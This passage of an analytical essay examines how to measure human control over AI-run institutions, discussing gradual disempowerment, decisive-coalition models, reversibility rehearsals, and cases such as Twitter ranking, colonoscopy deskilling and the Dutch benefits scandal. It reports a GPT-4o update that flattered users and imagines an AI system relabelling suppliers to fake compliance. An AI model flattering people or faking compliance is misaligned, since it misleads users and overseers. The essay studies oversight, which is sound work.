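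Written reasons can become a formality too, especially if the directors ask an AI system to write them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes agendas and inspection records as part of good oversight, but admits that organisations could turn them into "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator without changing anything.

### Measuring gradual disempowerment

Tests like these suit a single board or office, but the gradual disempowerment thesis concerns whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without any sudden takeover. The paper's argument is that these systems serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse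 to fire, which gives them influence even where nobody cares about their welfare. As AI replaces people in these roles, people lose that influence. Nobody has to plan this, because a firm or country that replaces people can outcompete one that doesn't. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another, for instance when AI-run firms use their profits to influence the law.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking human influence in each area. The measures below are examples of their approach, and most of them are consistent with both a harmless explanation and a worrying one.

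| Area | Possible measure | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Share of national income that goes to human labour | People work less and live on shares in AI firms | People lose their income and their bargaining power |
| Economy | Share of major business decisions that AI makes | Owners set the aims and AI works out the details | Owners no longer understand or direct the firm |
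| Culture | Share of popular writing, music and video that AI produces | More people can make what they imagine | People mostly pick from what AI offers |
| Politics | Role of AI in drafting and applying laws | Legislators understand more of what they vote on | Legislators vote on laws they can't follow |

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures track AI use, which can rise without people losing power. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may be more powerful because they can build things they couldn't before. The post also contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who types prompts and chooses among the results. A count of AI-generated pictures would not distinguish between them. The post suggests adding interviews with people who use AI in each field. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment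 in individual chatbot conversations.

Another option is to measure power directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases a formal measure of power on a person's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. The LessWrong post raises a problem for such measures, since someone with a remote control for the whole universe isn't very powerful if nobody has told her what the buttons do. *A Fair Objective* partly meets this objection by taking account of people's beliefs and limited reasoning. But it also proposes that AI systems pursue the measure as their objective, which would make human power a target. It accepts that this may create some undesirable incentives along with many good ones. The measure also leaves out people's ability to affect one another's power, which is a large part of politics.

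### How much control did people have before?

The thesis starts from the claim that today's institutions serve human preferences fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim these institutions are just, only that AI threatens whatever responsiveness they have. Critics think even this overstates how responsive institutions are. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* says people are already losing influence over economic, political and cultural institutions. Another critic points out that a majority of citizens in a democracy couldn't reliably get a particular company to switch off a data centre, because laws and procedures protect the company. Rich people and large firms had outsized power long before AI.

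The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) used 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 to test how much influence ordinary Americans have. Once they allowed for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups, ordinary people's preferences had almost no separate effect on policy. Ordinary people still often got what they wanted, which looks like control, but richer Americans often wanted the same thing. Other political scientists replied that ordinary and rich Americans agree on most questions, and that ordinary people win nearly half the time when the two disagree.

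Gilens and Page faced the same problem as the hospital auditor. When everyone agrees, the outcome doesn't show who is in charge, so they used cases where people disagreed. The same approach could work for AI-run institutions, as long as people sometimes prefer a different outcome from the one the AI system would choose, and somebody records both.

Their result is a problem for the gradual disempowerment thesis because, if ordinary people had little influence to begin with, a further fall would be hard to detect and AI might not be its main cause. A further fall could still do harm, since a public that rarely gets its way may be able to stop the worst policies. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* expected AI to concentrate power in some people, or in misaligned AI systems, rather than disempower everyone. National averages would be a poor measure of that outcome, because a few people's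 gains could offset everyone else's losses.

### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), the mathematician Alvin Moon and Boudreaux try to formalize collective control using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. Their main concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is one that would stop being decisive if it lost any member.

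In a council of five people that decides by majority, any three members who agree can carry a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three. The table, worked out for this illustration, shows what happens if the council gives votes to AI systems one at a time.

| Council | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
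| 5 people, 2 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| 5 people, 4 AI systems | 5 | 126 | 1 |
| 5 people, 5 AI systems | 6 | 210 | 0 |

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. The example shows why composition matters. By the last row, five people who all agree can no longer decide anything without an AI system's vote, although the rise in minimal coalitions from 10 to 210 might suggest that power has spread more widely. The counts may even understate this loss of human control, because if the five AI systems run on the same model and always vote alike, they need only one human ally, whereas the five people rarely all agree.

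In the model, people can lose agency in three ways. Moon and Boudreaux call one of them AI enfranchisement, which means giving AI systems a vote. Human disenfranchisement means removing people from decisions, as when a city lets software issue parking permits and closes the committee that used to issue them. AI agenda control means that AI systems shape which options people see. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the three because people don't know about the options they never saw.

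The measures are also hardest to apply to agenda control. If an AI system picks the options for the original five-person council, any three members can still decide between those options, so a count based on the council's votes doesn't change. An auditor would have to include the options that the system discarded. She could ask for a list of them, or have a separate team draw up its own proposals and check which ones the council never received.

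Counting coalitions also requires knowing who really decides, and few institutions vote on everything they do. A doctor who always follows an AI system's diagnosis still has full authority on paper, so the auditor would need the planted cases or random refusals described earlier to tell whose coalition is decisive. Moon and Boudreaux's model is therefore more useful for organising evidence about control than for producing it.

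*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory differently. It treats the AI system itself as the rule that turns people's preferences into a decision, and examines whether that rule meets accepted standards. One standard might be that if everybody prefers one policy to another, the system never picks the other. Researchers could test this by giving the system different sets of preferences and checking whether its choices change. That comes closer to a counterfactual test, though it is of little use for a system that never takes in people's preferences.

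### Could people take the decision back?

Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. They treat this as the point of irreversibility and propose measuring how far away it is. Nothing in the mathematics makes this state permanent or specific to AI. An absolute monarch is also a single minimal coalition, and people have overthrown monarchs. Boudreaux expects permanence for practical reasons. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of institutions would be slow and expensive.

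For this reason their most useful recommendation may be to test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. Suppose 200 people in a benefits office used to decide 10,000 claims a week, 50 each. The office now uses an AI system and employs 20 people, who check some of its decisions. The minister can legally switch the system off, but the remaining staff could then decide only 1,000 claims a week, leaving 9,000 undecided. If it took a year to hire and train replacements, the backlog would reach almost half a million claims. A one-week rehearsal would reveal the staff shortage before anyone needed to switch the system off.

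Keeping people ready to take over is expensive, and most organisations will never use all the capacity they pay for. Losing some of that capacity isn't always a disaster. Few people could now run a telephone exchange by hand, and nobody seems to feel powerless because of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that delegating decisions doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective rights to decide, can replace the system and have institutions able to change the arrangement. It adds that there is no agreed single scale for the capacity to control AI, so nobody can yet show that AI's capabilities are outrunning human control by subtracting a measure of one from a measure of the other.

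Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisions about war, democratic government and critical infrastructure. That would set a clear limit, but institutions could easily comply by employing people who sign whatever they receive. In June 2026 Boudreaux said that RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making in different settings. If an audit included rehearsals, institutions would find it much harder to pass with signatures alone.

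### Setting goals and changing them

RAND's model is about who can decide. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on whether people can get what they want. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. People who want the sun to rise tomorrow don't control it, because it would rise anyway. Similarly, good supplies at a fair price don't show that the hospital's directors are in control if the system would have bought the same things whatever they wanted.

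Chin and colleagues list four requirements for human control. People must be able to set goals and later reset them. They need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of an organisation's parts must also fit well enough with those of the whole. A thermostat can satisfy all four requirements. Someone who sets an office to 20 degrees doesn't decide when the heating comes on, but she is in control if the thermometer works, the boiler can cope with a cold night and she can change the setting tomorrow.

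On this definition, an institution could hand nearly every decision to AI and remain under human control, though counting who makes the decisions would suggest otherwise. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. All the decisive coalitions are still human, because judges decide every case, but the judges can no longer reliably reach the right verdict.

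The definition suggests another test for the hospital board. The directors could tell the system to prefer local suppliers, even at a higher price, and check whether the next month's purchases change. This test has an advantage over planted mistakes because it shows whether the directors can steer the system towards options it had been leaving out. Somebody would have to visit a few suppliers, since a system under pressure to comply might relabel a distant firm as local.

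Chin and colleagues let the people who set a goal, and the circumstances, determine what counts as attainable and reliable. This makes the definition flexible enough to cover a parcel company or the whole field of mathematics, but it prevents comparison on a single scale. It also creates a loophole, because a town that gives up on everything its AI-run council won't deliver will achieve all its remaining goals. Chin and colleagues do count swapping productive goals for unproductive ones as a loss of control, and cite recommendation systems that radicalise their users. But someone then has to judge which goals are productive, which raises the same problem as Lukes's account of shaped preferences.

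They also insist that control is relative, since one group may have it while another has lost it. A well-studied example is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which since August 2016 has used software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. A 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues found that the scores alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took up their cases. The hotline workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. This is good evidence of human control, because the researchers could compare what the software alone would have done with what happened. But only the workers had this control, as the families had no comparable way to change a decision.

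### Which objections reach the record?

Many public bodies try to give affected people a say through meetings, hearings and consultations. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that these often fail because of how institutions record them, a problem they call the "legibility trap". The officials Scott described recorded land and people in standard categories, and Pandey and Saxena think modern agencies do the same to objections. An agency counts meetings and sorts comments into themes it chose beforehand. A request to protect people's data fits one of these themes, but a demand that the agency not use the system at all usually doesn't, so the agency leaves it out of the record.

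They studied 22 documents, of which eight concerned the Allegheny software, seven concerned facial recognition by police in Detroit, and seven concerned surveillance technology in Oakland, California. Most were official, such as contracts, evaluations and ordinances, and a few came from community groups or public reporting. Their method, critical discourse analysis, involves reading closely how a text presents those who speak and those who decide. For each document they asked

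- whether residents' views appear as a quotation, a paraphrase, a statistic or not at all
- what words describe the residents' contribution, such as "feedback" or "refusal"
- what words justify the decision, such as "evidence-based"
- where in the document the residents' views appear
- what residents said elsewhere that the document leaves out.

In Allegheny, an official question-and-answer document describes community engagement as a priority and mentions six meetings held for the project. A separate evaluation lists those consulted, including agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists families who might receive a score as participants. At the meetings, participants discussed whether the software would collect new data. Other researchers had heard affected families object that the software treats poverty as a sign of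 danger to children, but Pandey and Saxena found no official document that accepted or rejected this objection.

Detroit's police department signed its facial-recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. By 2020 civil rights groups had organised opposition through several council hearings. At one of them Tawana Petty, a local organiser, said that the city was using racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilman who supported the contract cited what victims of crime wanted in reply. The council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that this turned a charge of racial injustice into one preference among others, which the council could override. In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before police acquire new surveillance technology. The ordinance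 exempts emergencies, and the police decide what counts as an emergency.

Oakland came closest to giving residents real power. Its law requires the city council to approve any surveillance technology before the city acquires it, after considering advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission. Pandey and Saxena credit four features: the law gave the council a binding power to refuse before any particular proposal arrived, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to show that the benefits outweighed the costs, and the city had to report every year. The city therefore could not act without consultation, which in Allegheny was only something the county could report having done.

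Oakland's escape was only partial. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had asked for. The law also resulted from years of organising by residents with good legal advice. Because this is a single partial success, nobody can tell which of the four features mattered, or whether the organising mattered more than all of them.

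The study's evidence has other limits, some of which Pandey and Saxena acknowledge. All three cases are American, and all had organised opponents. Both researchers coded every document and settled differences by discussion, but they report no statistic for how often they agreed. Deciding that something is missing takes judgement, and they looked for omissions only where another document showed that people had raised the point. Their account of the Detroit debate relies on a local radio station's report, which can't establish everything council members said.

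More fundamentally, documents can't show what officials would have done with a fuller record. An official may have seriously considered the families' objection and still left it out of the report. The council might have renewed the Detroit contract even if the minutes had quoted Petty in full. Pandey and Saxena chose documents over interviews because they wanted to know what happens to people's views in the official record. Their evidence is good on that question but weaker on whether the recording caused the outcome. The Oakland evidence has a similar gap, because it concerns the legal power to refuse a technology and not a case in which the city refused one.

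They recommend that agencies publish demands not to use a system, along with dissenting testimony, and fund independent reviewers. But they argue that none of this will help much unless someone outside the agency has the authority to act on it. They say a well-designed consultation would prove them wrong if it made a public AI system accountable to residents without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the studies they reviewed.

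After years of campaigning, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". If people like her stop coming to hearings, the minutes will show fewer objections.

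## Have algorithmic systems already raised a measure while an unmeasured good declined?

A city that judged its technology by the number of objections would count Petty's absence as an improvement. To see whether algorithmic systems have already produced improvements of this kind, we can ask what people measured in each of the best-known cases, whether it got better, what they lost, and how anyone found out. The answers are much firmer for some cases than for others.

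### Twitter's ranked timeline

Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, let users choose between two timelines. One showed tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them. In April 2023 the ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so it succeeded by the company's measure.

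Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people wanted the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm showed them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each political side.

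The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the newest-first tweets varied among themselves.

| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a rival political group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
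| Wish to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Ranking had real but modest effects. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 percent of newest-first tweets, and the average ranked political tweet would be less wanted than about 57 percent of newest-first political tweets.

Overall, people were slightly happier with the ranked tweets, so if Twitter had asked users about their timelines as a whole, it might have concluded that nothing was wrong. The loss appeared only when the researchers looked at political tweets separately. It was much smaller than in the earlier worked example of a recommendation system, where everything outside the proxy fell to zero.

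Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The reordered feed was less angry and hostile, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. A survey answer is a proxy too, and a platform that optimised for it might show people less from those they disagree with. The researchers got a better result when they chose the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets. But they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, far fewer than a real platform has.

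The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged tweets one by one rather than scrolling through them as people normally do.

### Did ranked feeds polarise people?

Someone who feels worse about the other party just after reading a tweet may not feel that way for long. During the 2020 United States election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds, and measured their attitudes between two weeks and three months after the start. Milli and colleagues report that these experiments found no significant effect on affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. A companion study found that reshared posts increased the amount of political news people saw but did not detectably affect their beliefs or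 opinions.

These experiments measure lasting attitudes better than a survey taken right after each tweet, and their results make a large, quick effect on individual readers unlikely. But ranking may also affect readers indirectly. If it rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts also reach readers who use a newest-first timeline. The experiments could not test this because changing some users' feeds does not change what everyone else has learned to write.

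Milli and colleagues' audit is therefore good evidence that the ranking showed people political tweets they didn't want, but weak evidence that it made anyone more hostile in the long run.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

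For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the signals that reward the model during training. It also changed the model's memory of users and its access to recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

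Suppose a candid answer normally scores two points more than a flattering one, and each of two changes narrows the gap by 1.2 points. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores 0.8 points higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points higher, and training then makes flattery more common.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The company released the model on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease.

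OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice could have reached many of them.

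This case fits the theory closely. Users' approval looked good while the model became less honest with them, and no launch test measured that kind of honesty. The testers' unease resembles Scott's *mētis*, since long practice had let them notice something they couldn't yet turn into a rule.

The account comes from OpenAI, though, and gives no figures for how much approval rose or how many people received harmful advice. It also doesn't show that testers' impressions are generally a better guide than figures. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year. If testers had felt uneasy before all of them, we could learn very little from their unease about this one.

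User feedback also helped expose the problem after the release, so people's reactions do have some value. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before a launch and may block a launch because of testers' impressions, even when the figures look good.

### The Claude conversations that users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* looked for a related problem on a larger scale. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The paper analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks.

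- **Distorted beliefs.** Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues and government agencies are secretly following him.
- **Borrowed moral judgements.** A user might ask whether her partner is abusive and accept the verdict without thinking about what she wants from the relationship.
- **Borrowed actions.** A user might send a romantic partner messages that Claude wrote, word for word, and come back for the next one.

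To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a stronger model rated each risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test, because a severe risk rated as moderate would still count as within one level.

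Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 of them. The overall average also hides large differences between subjects. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of use.

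The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted on Claude's words in a way that didn't reflect their own values, and these users often seemed to regret it. One group had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and later told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". So ratings can reveal a harm that the user notices, but they are much worse at revealing a false belief, because a person who holds one thinks it is true and may be grateful for it.

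This is some of the most direct evidence that a satisfaction measure can favour the conversations that worry researchers. But a risk is not the same as a harm. Many people who ask for help with a difficult message may be better off for it, and someone in distress may give a thumbs-up because Claude was kind. The researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a different answer. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow users to find out what happened next. (They point out that this also hides harm, since people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.)

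Conversations with moderate or severe risks became more common among rated conversations during the year, especially after May 2025. The study does not attribute the increase to any one cause. Newer versions of Claude may have contributed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

A further test gave a more reassuring result. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference and generated 32 answers to each. They then chose the answers scored highest by Anthropic's preference model, a reward model that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, whereas users' thumbs-up ratings might have led us to expect a clear increase. *Who's in Charge?* therefore shows that users' ratings are a poor safeguard, but it does not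 show that Anthropic's training has made people less independent.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a small camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge these doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can now mark suspicious growths on the screen, and in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, they raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

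In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined what happened to the same doctors' work when the AI was off. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which the system switched on or off automatically according to the date. This allowed the researchers to compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

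Before AI was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, with the AI off, they found them in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the drop is real, the endoscopists would find no adenoma in about 60 more patients per thousand when working without the AI.

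A drop like this would also affect how we read the trials that favour AI, which compare examinations with and without it during the same period. If working with AI makes doctors worse without it, part of the measured benefit comes from that decline. If AI-assisted examinations had a detection rate 8.1 points above the new Polish rate of 22.4 percent, they would reach 30.5 percent, only 2.1 points above the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. This calculation combines figures from different places, so it shows only how large the distortion could be.

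The Polish result has other possible explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, seasonal variation and differences between patients. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The association with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

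Some of the Polish figures are also reassuring. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after.

### A newer study finds no lasting loss

A prospective trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such decline. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured how often doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

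| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Individually, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

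Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill could disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in how often doctors found them.

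It was also too small to rule out a serious loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a small improvement to a fall of roughly 5 percentage points, almost as large as the Polish drop. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*, a review of new methods for detecting this cancer, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

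The same review raises a doubt about using the detection rate as a measure. Many of the extra adenomas that AI finds are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI leads to fewer cancers or deaths. AI also leads doctors to remove more harmless growths, which *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* warns may add laboratory costs and worry patients without preventing cancer. A higher detection rate therefore helps patients only to the extent that the extra growths would have become dangerous.

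### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For several years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters when they claimed childcare benefit. It ordered tens of thousands of them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that some parents lost their jobs, marriages, health or homes because of the smallest mistakes on a form. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

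People often cite the scandal as a warning about algorithms, because the authority used one to help choose cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. An inaccurate form is a poor proxy for fraud, since honest people make mistakes. But officials also confused error with fraud without using the software. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, telling a parliamentary committee that the government "applies the word fraud to anyone who makes a misstep."

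This makes it hard to say whether the measure improved. If every mistake counts as fraud, punishing more innocent parents raises the figure for fraud detected, so a rise in that figure would not have shown that the policy was working.

A simple formula helps to separate the software from the law. Let *n* be the number of families whose claims officials examine, *m* the share of those claims that contain a mistake, and *c* the average cost of a mistake to the family. The total cost to families is then

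*H* = *n* × *m* × *c*

Suppose, as an invented example, that officials examine 1,000 claims picked out by the model, 30 percent contain a mistake, and each mistake costs the family €10,000. The families lose €3 million. If officials had picked claims at random and found mistakes in only 10 percent, the loss would have been €1 million. If they had kept the model but only asked families to correct their mistakes, at an average cost of €200, the loss would have been €60,000. A good scoring system under a harsh rule can therefore do much more damage than a poor one under a mild rule. Because the loss is the number of claims examined times the share with mistakes times the cost per mistake, nobody can say what percentage of it came from the software.

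Policy seems to have affected at least two of the factors. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was “blind to the people”* (2024), digitisation and budget cuts left people with less help filling in their forms, which would tend to increase mistakes. Stricter fraud laws then led agencies to punish innocent mistakes more severely.

The formula doesn't account for who was harmed. Dutch News reports that the authority treated dual nationality as a risk factor, so the burden fell unfairly on some families. Removing nationality from the model might not have solved this, because a postcode can be correlated with nationality or ethnicity, as Amnesty International points out.

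Parliament's inquiry mostly emphasized people and laws. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice") is the Dutch House of Representatives' 2024 report. Its first conclusion is that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and changing the law laid the basis for much of the misery. The committee's chairman, van Nispen (2024), said when presenting the report that all three branches of the state had been blind. Dutch News adds that members of parliament and the press had created hype about fraud. Scott valued democratic pressure as a check on officials, but here it pushed officials in the wrong direction.

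The parents knew what they had lost without an inquiry, but their knowledge had too little effect on the people who could act on it. Much the same was true of the objections that Pandey and Saxena found missing from American official documents. The reported number of victims was at least 10,000 in early 2021 and tens of thousands by 2024. The scandal is strong evidence that a government can ruin people while it believes it is fighting fraud, but the risk model was only one part of the scandal.

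### Losses that nobody has found

This section can only include losses that somebody eventually measured or documented. The cases are therefore evidence of delay and neglect, but not of losses that are never detected.

The delays varied widely. OpenAI recognised its mistake two days after finishing the release. The Polish figures date from 2021 and 2022, but Budzyń and colleagues did not publish them until August 2025, by which time many more clinics could have bought the technology. The Dutch parents waited years for the government to admit that it had wronged them.

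None of the discoveries required a new way to measure human welfare. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see a tweet, and the Polish researchers checked what doctors found with the AI turned off. People could have measured these goods, at least roughly, much earlier.

We can't use these cases to estimate how many losses remain hidden. We would know of five losses if there had been only five and people had found them all, or if there had been 500 and people had found one in a hundred.

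There is a selection problem in the other direction too. These cases are famous because something seemed to go wrong, much as Scott's schemes are famous because they failed. Companies adjust their feeds and chatbots constantly, and few researchers study a change that raised a measure and harmed nobody. The cases establish that an improving measure can hide a loss, or at least distract people from it, but not how often this happens. Even among these five, the evidence that a measure rose, that something valuable declined, and that the first caused the second is rarely complete. (The same is true of the earlier finding that firms using more AI had less stable software.)

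| Case | What people measured | Did it improve? | What people may have lost | How the loss came to light | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's ranked timeline | Engagement and time on the site | Yes, in Twitter's own experiments | Political tweets they wanted to see | Outside researchers surveyed users | Similar experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no lasting polarisation |
| GPT-4o update | Users' ratings and automated tests | They looked good, but OpenAI gave no figures | Honest advice | Testers felt uneasy, then problems appeared in early use | The only detailed account is the company's own |
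| Claude conversations | Thumbs-up ratings | Higher in riskier conversations, which is not a rise over time | Accurate beliefs and independent judgement | Researchers used AI to classify conversations | Most of the evidence concerns risk, not harm |
| AI-assisted colonoscopy | Adenoma detection rate | Yes, in pooled trials | Skill at working without AI | A trial switched the AI off on some days | A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss |
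| Dutch childcare benefits | Suspected fraud | Unclear, because honest mistakes counted as fraud | Fair treatment, income and homes | Parliamentary inquiries documented what parents already knew | Harsh laws and policy did much of the damage |

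## Can AI make visible what older measures missed?

Milli and colleagues learned which tweets people didn't want by asking about each one. Few institutions ask so carefully, because somebody has to read the answers. If each of a million city residents described the past year in 500 words, an official reading 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week, would take about 16 years to read them all. Scott's officials couldn't read that much, so they sorted people into categories they could count. Copies of a language model working in parallel could read all the descriptions in days.

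If officials simplified because they couldn't read everything, an institution that uses AI to read for it can simplify less. Residents could describe their problems in their own words, and officials wouldn't have to guess in advance which problems to ask about. When a new worry came up, officials could go back to interviews from five years ago and check whether people had already mentioned it. They couldn't do this with satisfaction scores, because a "3" doesn't show what the person was thinking.

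Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* reports that Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, used AI to listen to voters and found groups that conventional politics wasn't representing, though its chatbot "didn't listen to everything."

### Thick description

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that language models could extend legibility, in Scott's sense, to what people find meaningful. They distinguish thin descriptions of what people do, which give facts or numbers without context, from thick descriptions, which also explain what an action means to the people involved. They take the term "thick description" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz.

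Kommers and colleagues' main example is the Kula Ring. People in the Trobriand Islands used to cross dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. Even a perfect record of these trades would make them look pointless. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski explained that the objects symbolized achievement and social standing. Kommers and colleagues compare judging the trades by the thin record to judging a Super Bowl trophy by how much soup it holds.

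A description can be in words and still be thin. "The tenant was dissatisfied" gives an official little more than a low score would.

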